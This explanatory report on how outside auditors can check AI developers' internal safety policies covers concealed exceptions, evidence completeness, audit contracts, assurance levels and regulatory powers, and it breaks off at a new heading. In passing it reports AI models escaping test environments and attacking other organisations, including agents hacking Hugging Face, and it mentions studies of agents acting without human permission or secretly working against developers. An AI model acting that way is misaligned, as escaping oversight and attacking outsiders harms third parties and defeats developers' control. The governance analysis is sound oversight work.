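# Auditing an AI developer's internal policies when insiders know more than the auditors

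## What insiders know, what outsiders see, and what an audit can settle

AI developers, the companies that build advanced AI models, run their safety work by internal policies, which set the tests a model must pass, who may release it and who can grant an exception. The leading developers also publish a safety framework, a document on how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) report that twelve companies have one, and the law in some places now requires it. Anyone can read a framework, but only people inside the company can see whether staff follow it and what other rules the company has.

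An auditor is an independent outsider who checks a developer's claims and practices against evidence the public does not have. Companies often call auditors evaluators or assessors. Staff know which documents exist and why the company made each decision, but the auditor learns these things only when someone reveals them. Homewood and colleagues point out that senior managers, the board and employees on unrelated projects may also be unable to tell whether the responsible teams follow the company's framework. A chief executive can therefore wrongly assure an auditor, in good faith, that the company has no exceptions to its rules.

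### The rules and who sees them

The framework is usually broad. The procedures under it specify which tests to run, on which version of a model, and what score counts as a pass. The teams that do the work read these, along with some safety and legal staff. A release checklist lists a procedure's steps for somebody to tick off before a launch, and the completed copies tend to stay with the release team. An exception memo records permission to depart from a rule, either for one release or as a standing arrangement, and often only the people who requested or approved it ever have reason to open it.

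Some of a company's rules are never written down. A team may get into the habit of accepting last month's test results for a slightly altered model, and new members pick up the habit by watching. When David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026, he argued that people need to look past specific rules to the culture of the companies. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his resignation essay in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Auditors therefore have to treat settled practice as policy, along with formal documents. Even unwritten practice leaves traces, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how audits of these companies should work, lists many of the places to look for them, including approval emails, request tickets, escalation threads, decision logs and board minutes.

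The example developer is a hypothetical company with 2,000 employees, 100 of them in the teams that release models. In its published framework, the company promises to test every model for dangerous capabilities before any internal use, meaning use by its own staff. Internal use matters because internal tools can have broader permissions than the public product. But the company also has an unpublished exception that lets a release team skip the tests. Forty of the 100 release staff know about the exception. They have used it in 6 of the company's 120 internal releases, and 30 of the 500,000 documents in the company's archive mention it.

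The exception affects 5% of internal releases, appears in 0.006% of the documents, and contradicts the framework's promise about "every model". It is a concealed rule, meaning a rule in force that bears on a public claim and that the company withholds from outsiders. Concealing it does not require a large conspiracy, because 60 of the 100 release staff do not know about the exception and can repeat the public promise sincerely.

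### Four ways the public picture can be wrong

A company may have rules it never published. In August 2025 Reuters reported on a leaked Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. The rules permitted romantic conversations with children. *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*, the Reuters story as carried by Dawn, reports that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document, and that Meta confirmed it was authentic and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Senator Markey's *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots* notes that the company later said including them was an error.

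Engadget's *An internal Meta AI document said chatbots could have 'sensual' conversations* reports Meta's reply that its policies prohibited such content and that, "separate from the policies", there were hundreds of examples, notes and annotations. An auditor who had asked Meta for its policies on children might have received a truthful answer and never seen the working guidance. Auditors cannot find a gap like this one from public text. They need the document itself or a person who has used it.

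A developer may also publish a rule and then not follow it, and the evidence of that lies in records of what staff did. At the example developer, an auditor who compared the date of each internal release with the date of its test results would find six releases with no earlier results. Messages between staff can also be evidence. In 2026 The New York Times reported, in a story that DT Next ran as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, that two OpenAI employees had emailed executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring new models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead quickly to keep the release on time. Models later broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations. OpenAI said it took security reports seriously, and the story does not tie the warnings to a breach of any particular published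 rule. Still, emails like these can establish what staff knew and when, and outsiders learned of them only because somebody showed them to reporters.

Staff and the public sometimes read a published rule differently. In September 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, committed to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model under third-level protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not publicly defined the fourth. A spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision that had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for the fourth level, but Obsolete replied that the detailed warning-sign tests promised in 2023 were still missing. Whether Anthropic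 broke its promise or revised it depends on which version of the policy a reader treats as binding.

Vague wording makes such disputes likely. Homewood and colleagues cite OpenAI's first framework, which described its risk thresholds as "speculative", and warn that a reviewer may have to report that compliance is impossible to determine. An auditor should look for evidence of the internal definition in training material for new staff, comments on drafts, and the answers several people give when asked separately what a term means.

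Lastly, the company's account of a past decision may be false or partial. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of its risk report. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but it also said that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has read private versions of Anthropic's risk reports. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public sentence matched its best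 estimate, but readers could not learn from it how close the judgment had been. Only material from the time of the decision, such as drafts, minutes or the private version itself, can show that.

One set of facts can fit several of these descriptions. Suppose an auditor finds the six untested releases at the example developer. A hurried team may have broken the rule, or it may have used an exception that the auditor has not seen. Staff may say that a small trial does not count as "internal use". If the company has told the public that every release this year passed its tests, it has also given a false account. The auditor has to find out which descriptions apply because the remedies differ. For example, discipline makes sense for a team that ignored a rule, but not for one that followed a memo from its managers.

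### Accuracy and completeness

How much an auditor can establish depends on whether the evidence is accurate, meaning that what the developer shows is true, and complete, meaning that the developer has shown everything that matters.

Checking accuracy is laborious but straightforward because the auditor has a specific claim to check. Given a test report, the auditor can rerun the test, compare the report with the computer logs, or ask the engineer who ran the test. Each method can provide corroboration, which is support from a source that the person making the claim does not control.

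Completeness is harder to check because the auditor has no particular item to start from. Suppose the example developer hands over its framework, its checklist and the records of 114 internal releases, all of which were tested on time. Every page is genuine, but the developer has left out the releases that were not tested on time, and the true compliance rate is 95%. The auditor will find full compliance whether they sample 20 of the records or read all 114, because neither method can turn up a release that is missing from the records.

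To find out what is missing from the documents a company provides, auditors need evidence from elsewhere. If computing records show 120 models in internal use and the company has produced papers for 114, the auditor knows that papers for six are missing, even without knowing anything about those models. For the most demanding audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest this kind of compute accounting, together with random samples of logs, systematic comparison of public and private documents, and protected channels for whistleblowers (insiders who report suspected wrongdoing). An auditor who has none of these falls back on an attestation, a formal statement by the developer that, for instance, it has handed over every relevant document. At the lowest of the AI Assurance Levels, the scale of audit depth that Brundage and colleagues propose, auditors take such statements largely at face value.

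Incomplete evidence does not imply bad faith. An employee searching 500,000 documents for 30 that matter may miss them, and a lawyer may read a request narrowly. Missing evidence also does less damage when auditors and readers know about it, because readers can then discount the conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that the reviewers had not examined whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. For a deeper study that autumn, METR held about 15 interviews on an agreed scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic judged information too sensitive to provide. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes these terms, along with METR's remark that its understanding of one central question changed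 several times as it received more detailed information.

### Checking a model and checking an organisation

Much outside scrutiny of AI consists of giving models tasks, scoring the results and reporting what the models can do. This reveals little about a developer's rules. *Auditing large language models* (2023) separates governance audits, which look at a company's processes, from audits of models and applications, which look at performance, and recommends coordinating them. At the example developer, an auditor might test one of the six models that skipped the procedure and find it harmless, but the developer would still have broken the promise in its framework. Staff can also follow a rule that is too weak, which is why Homewood and colleagues distinguish a review of compliance from a review of whether the framework is adequate.

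Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging a whole company from one part of it. An audit may find the flagship product well controlled but miss an internal model with wider permissions. It may examine one configuration before the company relaxes a filter or connects a new tool. Or it may confirm that the public interface is secure while the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, sit on a poorly protected server. A thief who took the weights could run the model without any of the safeguards.

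Some recent work assesses whole companies. METR describes its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* as "entity-based rather than model-specific". METR tested the participating companies' most capable internal models and collected non-public information on how each company used and monitored AI internally. The companies then approved which of that information METR could disclose. This kind of audit depends more heavily on insiders than a model test does, because auditors can run a model again to get new evidence, but can study a past decision only through what people wrote down, kept, and are willing to talk about.

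### Why companies keep some policies confidential

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything, and an auditor who treats each confidential document as an admission of wrongdoing will usually be wrong.

Security is the clearest reason for developers to keep some internal policies from outsiders. An attacker who reads how monitors spot misuse can learn to avoid them, and developers already withhold details of how someone might use AI to make biological or chemical weapons. Sharing information with reviewers is also risky. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

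Commercial secrecy is harder to assess from outside because it often comes with a safety argument. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it could not publish all the information relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, like training and computing data, was commercially sensitive. Soon afterwards, it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. The argument is reasonable,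 but it also coincides with the company's business interest, and readers who cannot see the removed passages cannot tell how much each motive influenced the decision.

Companies also have legal reasons to withhold information from auditors. Privacy rules limit access to some data, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain technical information. Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers, and a company that shows them to an outsider may lose the protection. Even the METR staff who work inside Anthropic with company hardware and office space cannot see customer data, privileged material or model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. If a lawyer drafted the exception memo as legal advice, the company may have an undisputed right to withhold the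 most important document in the audit.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought it understandable that the leaked Meta document was confidential, but he was frustrated because documents like it are among the best guides to how these systems will behave. He also wished AI companies were more open about such decisions. Brundage and colleagues say that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, an auditor should draw an adverse inference, that is, count the refusal against the company.

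Auditors can ask whether the developer's reason for secrecy applies to the specific information withheld. Most of the reasons above justify withholding details, but few justify withholding the fact that a rule exists. The example developer could fairly keep its test questions, pass marks and the names of unreleased models secret, and still add to its framework that release teams may skip the tests in some cases.

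## Agreeing the terms: who appoints the auditor, what it may see and what it may publish

A private auditor generally has no legal right to read an AI developer's files, so what it sees depends on a contract. The developer knows its own weak points when it negotiates, but the auditor has to accept limits before learning what they exclude. Neither has a standard contract to start from. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded auditors, who work inside a developer for weeks or months, should see or how they should report. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code does not specify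 what this means in practice.

A draft contract can be tested on the example developer, whose concealed exception let release teams skip the promised tests on 6 of 120 internal releases. One badly drafted clause can stop an auditor from finding the exception, and another can keep it out of the report.

### Appointment and pay

Developers choose their own auditors, and some pay them. A developer can therefore discourage scrutiny without threatening anyone, because other firms will notice if it rehires the one that asked for the fewest files last time.

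The best measurement of this effect comes from Indian factories. The state of Gujarat required plants with high pollution potential to submit environmental audits, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants. The researchers left about half under the old system. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had independent engineers repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

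Under the old system, auditors hired by the plants reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on airborne particles, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just under the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a modest fall compared with the differences between plants.

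The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that appointment and pay can corrupt a report, but its numbers do not predict the size of the effect in AI. Auditors in Gujarat could measure emissions by putting a probe in a chimney, so the experiment tested whether they honestly reported facts they could check. An honest auditor would still miss the example developer's exception if the company withheld the records of the six untested releases. Duflo and colleagues also changed appointment, pay and re-checking together, so a developer that adopts only one of these changes should not expect the whole effect. Random assignment works only where several auditors can do the same job, which is not yet true of AI.

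Re-checking would be the easiest of these changes to copy. A second team can ask for a random sample of the same records directly from the company's archive and compare them with what the first auditor received, though it cannot repeat last year's release meeting.

AI auditors are funded in several ways. Anthropic has chosen Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as an embedded auditor, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes nothing from others. It discloses in every public report whether the company paid, and it refuses any funding that depends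 on its results. The nonprofit METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, though its *Featured Research* page lists companies that have provided access and tokens, meaning free use of their models.

METR refuses payment from the companies but still depends on them for access. A contract can reduce that dependence by setting a minimum term and barring the developer from ending the work early without a public explanation. Brundage and colleagues also propose standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between the industry and audit work.

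### Scope and access

The scope of an audit sets which questions the auditor may ask, and about which systems and dates. A developer that controls the scope has little need to hide documents. If the example developer limits the audit to its public products, the audit excludes all 120 internal releases, including the six untested ones. If it lets the auditor examine one internal release and chooses which, it will choose a tested one. Even an auditor who picked that release at random would have only a 5% chance of picking an untested one.

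The wording of the audit question matters as much as the list of systems. OpenAI's page about external testing described independent lab work as open-ended testing, in which outside teams apply their own methods to a particular capability. Those teams have freedom in how they test, but they have no reason to open the release log because they are asking what a model can do. An auditor of internal policies needs one clause that lets it follow evidence beyond the original scope and another that lets it list any requests the developer refused.

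Access covers the models, records, systems and time that auditors have to answer the audit's questions. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators often get little time and limited access to models and information, all of which can make their work less rigorous. Time is the easiest of these to overlook in a contract, but a developer that grants every request can still defeat an audit by taking three weeks over each one.

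Developers that open their systems to auditors risk leaks of confidential information, so auditors promise to protect it. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes security keys for logging in, a list of approved devices, and controls that let researchers see transcripts only from models they are authorised to work on. Anthropic and OpenAI wanted further protections because they worried that embedded staff would carry secrets to rivals, Reuters reported in October 2026. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the auditors at work, and barring auditors embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

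Both measures have drawbacks for the audit. An employee who watches the auditors learns which files interest them, and other staff will be reluctant to talk with a colleague in the room. An auditor who can serve only one developer at a time has more to lose by upsetting that developer.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit need to know how much scope and access the auditor had. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. Each level combines a length of engagement, a depth of access and an assumption about how honest the company is. The costs below are loose estimates from the same proposal.

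| Level | Duration and cost | Typical access | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Use of several model versions, with safety filters on or off; an organisation chart, written statements and interviews with key staff | The company's statements, largely at face value |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least; about $1 million or more | Partial access to model internals; samples of logs, computing records, release decisions and past incidents; interviews across several departments | That the areas sampled are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
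| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; continuing access to internal messages about safety; all relevant staff; authority to examine any decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, several independent teams and short-notice inspections | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to evade the checks |

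At AAL-1, an auditor of the example developer would read the framework and the 114 clean records and have little reason for doubt. Brundage and colleagues say that this level cannot detect intentional concealment, or gaps between documents and practice. AAL-2 auditors also look at practice, using release checklists and computing records, so they could notice the six missing releases. But they assume that the areas they sample are typical, and that assumption would be false if the company had chosen the sample.

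An auditor at AAL-3 would review safety exceptions as the company granted them. This is the first level at which the example developer could not rely on the auditor looking elsewhere, and the first at which Brundage and colleagues require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor. At AAL-4 they add rewards for whistleblowers who disclose computing that has not been accounted for, and they think governments would probably have to be involved.

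In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-1 achievable, expected AAL-2 to be achievable by about the middle of the year, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. They recommended AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading developers, so an audit that meets their target could still miss sophisticated fraud. The contract should therefore name the level the audit aims for, and the audit report should repeat it, so that readers don't mistake three weeks of AAL-1 work for a full assessment of the company.

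### Interviewees, publication and withdrawal

Staff know things that no document records, so the choice of interviewees can determine what an audit finds. Forty of the example developer's 100 release staff know about the exception. An auditor who picks ten of the 100 at random has a better than 99% chance of reaching at least one of them. If the developer picks the ten, it can choose only from the 60 who don't know, and all ten will honestly say that the company tests every model. Someone who knows may still not tell the auditor, which is a reason for the contract to require private interviews and to keep the list of interviewees from managers.

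Until recently, developers also had a lot of control over what was published. OpenAI wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it reported outside testers' findings in its own system cards, the safety documents it issues with new models, "where possible and relevant", so the company decided what was relevant. A more recent contract seen by Reuters can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

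This ordinary-looking clause could defeat an audit of internal policies, because a concealed rule is confidential by definition. The example developer could remove every mention of the exception under the contract's plain terms. A better clause would list the kinds of detail it protects, such as test questions or the names of unreleased models, and state that the existence of a rule that contradicts a public promise is never confidential. It would also let the auditor mark each cut and describe how it affects the conclusions.

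Developers can fairly ask to see a draft early, since auditors make mistakes. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. SecureBio shows developers its reports before publication but keeps control of the analysis and the write-up. A fixed notice period, after which the auditor may publish even if the developer objects, prevents the developer from using its right to comment to delay publication.

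Letting a developer withdraw from an audit gets less attention than letting it redact the report, but can do more damage. A developer that can withdraw quietly can wait to see the findings before deciding whether to do so. Suppose ten developers begin audits and the three with the worst results drop out. The public reads seven reassuring reports and has no way of knowing about the other three audits. Announcing each audit when it starts would solve most of this problem, because the public could see that a report was missing.

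An auditor may also soften a report for fear that the developer will refuse future access or sue. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs the company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research admitted that worry about deterring other developers from inviting them in had affected how they drafted their report on the attack by OpenAI's agents on the platform Hugging Face. In September 2026 evaluators issued a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal safe harbours for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice.

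### Three sets of terms from 2026

METR's early arrangements with developers were informal. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes trials before model launches in which companies supplied some non-public access and free computing, and argues that evaluators should have formal arrangements and commitments on access. Three sets of terms from 2026 show how far practice had moved.

The first was METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. METR studied whether AI agents inside these companies could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access, the highest of three tiers. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, all of which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models.

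| Clause | METR's pilot with four developers | Anthropic's top tier (METR) | OpenAI's four agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | One assessment window of a month | Employee-like access from October 2026 | Four months for Apollo; six weeks for Transluce |
| Scope | Risk from AI agents in internal use | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | A separate technical topic for each assessor |
| Access | Each company's most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning, and non-public facts about their use | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, with some exclusions | Selected models, data, documents and staff |
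| Publication | No company could veto the joint report | Anthropic cannot veto findings | Apollo publishes two reports; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Companies approved which non-public facts METR could use | Narrowly defined; METR may dispute cuts in public | Confidential material, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Developer's strongest lever | Leaving silently | Choosing who reaches this tier | Approving interviewees and attesting to what they say |

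METR's pilot improved on its earlier contracts, which required it to submit certain reports for the companies' approval. This time it sent them a draft a week before publication, for notice rather than approval, and made only minor edits. But any company could have left without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its information. METR offered that option because it needs good relations with developers. It also set a high bar for contesting redactions, and it sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. METR stands by the report but has said that the pilot's design could not provide robust accountability.

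Anthropic's top tier would give an auditor the best chance of finding a concealed exception. The METR team can use internal systems and may publish on the company's practices as well as its models. Anthropic cannot suppress its evaluators' conclusions, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, so the headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) is only partly right that the company would not be able to silence them. METR may question redactions in public without revealing the withheld information, so readers can learn of a dispute but be unable to judge it.

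The lower tiers give auditors much less. According to CNA, evaluators in Anthropic's first tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. A probation period is a sensible way to build trust, but it also means that SecureBio is reviewing the company that will decide whether to expand its role.

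OpenAI divided the work by subject. Apollo is examining whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether safeguards would catch them. METR is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. Transluce is checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire is analysing what happens inside models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, so Goodfire is closer to a contractor than an auditor.

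These are useful studies, and METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. But none of them would lead an auditor to ask whether release teams follow the company's published rules. Mowshowitz makes the same point in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, as part of a broader complaint that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged, but otherwise welcomes the agreements and praises the choice of assessors. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would come closer to examining whether release teams follow the rules because it would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

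The most unusual clause in the three arrangements bars Apollo from publishing anything it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

The clause guards against engineers who misremember or repeat a rumour, but it works badly for a concealed rule. Suppose an engineer at the example developer tells an auditor about the exception, and the auditor asks the company to attest to it. Managers then know what the auditor has heard, and because only 40 people know about the exception, they may guess who talked. If they refuse to attest, the auditor can publish the refusal, which will alert a careful reader that something is there. To publish the exception itself, the auditor needs a memo or a log, so how well the clause works depends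 on the auditor's access to documents.

### Negotiations, critics and replies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence", and Sam Altman, who runs the company, also pledged employee-like access. Yet Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had shifted.

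Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said it did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their methods, conclusions and choice of what to publish. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

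The strongest criticism came after OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams and can choose which staff they speak to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, but these points come from the published terms.

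OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope was narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed in October. METR had also proposed that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. Former OpenAI safety researchers, including three the company had recently dismissed, said the terms fell short of Altman's pledge.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected to OpenAI's rules on whom assessors may talk to. Assessors may hold substantive discussions only with staff on an approved list, unless they bring in management first, and they cannot read the company's internal chat. OpenAI's response also appears in Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which relays reporting by the American broadcaster NPR. Its spokesperson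 Gaby Raila said that no industry standards exist for embedded evaluation and that OpenAI expected to deepen these relationships. The company added that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

Raila is right that standards are lacking, but that does not explain why OpenAI's terms were so much narrower than those Anthropic had given METR a month before. Anthropic compares less well in its arrangement with SecureBio, which needs its approval to publish, whereas OpenAI cannot suppress Apollo's findings just because they are unfavourable. Each company has been more generous in some arrangements than in others, and has itself decided which.

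### The White House Accord and California's bills

Governments have so far done little to take that decision away from developers. In late September 2026 President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement with four safety measures. One was independent evaluation, which Anthropic describes as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but, as Reuters noted, the signatories did not specify how the reviews should work. OpenAI has cited its November agreements as supporting its commitments under the accord. A company could also cite a few weeks of AAL-1 testing by a firm that needs permission to publish.

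Two California bills introduced in 2025 addressed who should approve the auditors. An early version of SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over injuries. That defence would have given companies a strong reason to seek scrutiny, but also a reason to seek the most lenient certifier, as Gujarat's factories had, unless the state kept checking the certifiers' work.

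AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a channel for reporting their misconduct. A register would make it easier to catch an auditor who sells favourable reports. But the bill dealt with auditors' conduct, so an honest registered auditor would still have to negotiate with the developer over which files to see.

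## Obtaining the documents and testing whether the set is complete

Auditors can negotiate for a developer's files, regulators can demand them, courts can order the company to disclose them, and employees sometimes leak them. Each route yields different documents, and none guarantees a set that includes everything that matters. The auditor has to test for completeness separately.

### Consent, statute, courts and leaks

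A developer that agrees to an audit can show the auditor things an outsider would not know to ask for, such as the chat thread in which a team argued about a release. But the developer's staff usually retrieve the material. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe an inquiry at OpenAI in which they could ask for datasets but could not extract any from the company's systems themselves. Auditors in that position depend on the staff's judgment of what is relevant.

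Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to compel providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, to answer its questions whether or not they consent. Before then its AI Office could only engage with them informally, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Commission's main power, reproduced on its *Article 91* page, is to request the documentation that the EU's AI Act makes providers keep and "any additional information" it needs to assess their compliance. It must specify what it wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for any gaps. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe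 and fine AI model providers*.

The penalty for incomplete answers is especially useful in an audit. If the Commission asked the example developer for the records of all 120 internal releases and received only the 114 clean ones, the developer would risk a fine even though every page was genuine.

The European Commission's *Article 92* page describes its power to examine the model itself, including the source code, if documents are not enough. Its AI Office may first discuss internal testing, safeguards and procedures with the company. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand as much access to a model as the company's own employees have, and require the company to switch off logging that would reveal what the Commission's testers did. The Commission can also reopen a case that it closed based on incomplete information.

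The same regulation allows outside experts to carry out evaluations. When judging their independence, the Commission must consider any contract they have had with an AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. An embedded auditor may therefore find it harder to act for the regulator.

These powers have limits for an audit of internal policies. They exist to check compliance with the AI Act, which may not cover every promise a company has made. Neither article mentions searching offices or interviewing staff. The Act defines a provider partly as one that places a model or system on the market (artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the definition beside *Article 91*), so a company might dispute a request about a model it only uses internally. The Commission also has to specify what it wants, so it needs some idea of what exists.

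American states have begun to use their own powers against OpenAI over its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, fifteen state attorneys general directed the company to preserve all materials about the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Such a letter makes later deletion hard to excuse, but it doesn't require the company to hand over documents. Alabama went further and issued a subpoena, a compulsory demand for information, which its Attorney General's Office announced the same month in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

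California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the company had failed to secure and monitor the testing of its models, creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major lab had identified, and that it had been transparent about the incident.

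If the case goes forward, each side can demand documents relevant to the claims and question witnesses under oath. Those documents can include emails that no developer would agree to hand over in an audit contract. Because Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, internal rules on testing should be relevant. But legal advice stays privileged, judges often let companies keep disclosed documents out of public view, and a settlement can end the process before anyone outside the case learns what the documents contain.

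Plaintiffs also start with little inside knowledge. Bonta wrote that the extent of OpenAI's violations was unknown because of the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations", and he drew at least partly on what it had published about itself. In a separate complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office relied on personal knowledge only for OpenAI's public statements. It made its other allegations "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for claims believed without first-hand knowledge.

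A leak can get past all these barriers, including privilege, but it contains only what one insider can open and chooses to copy. The auditor must also confirm that a leaked document is authentic and still in force, as Reuters did by asking Meta about its chatbot standards. A leak is perhaps most useful as a lead, because the auditor can then request the document by title and date through another route.

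### How two lawyers overrated their search

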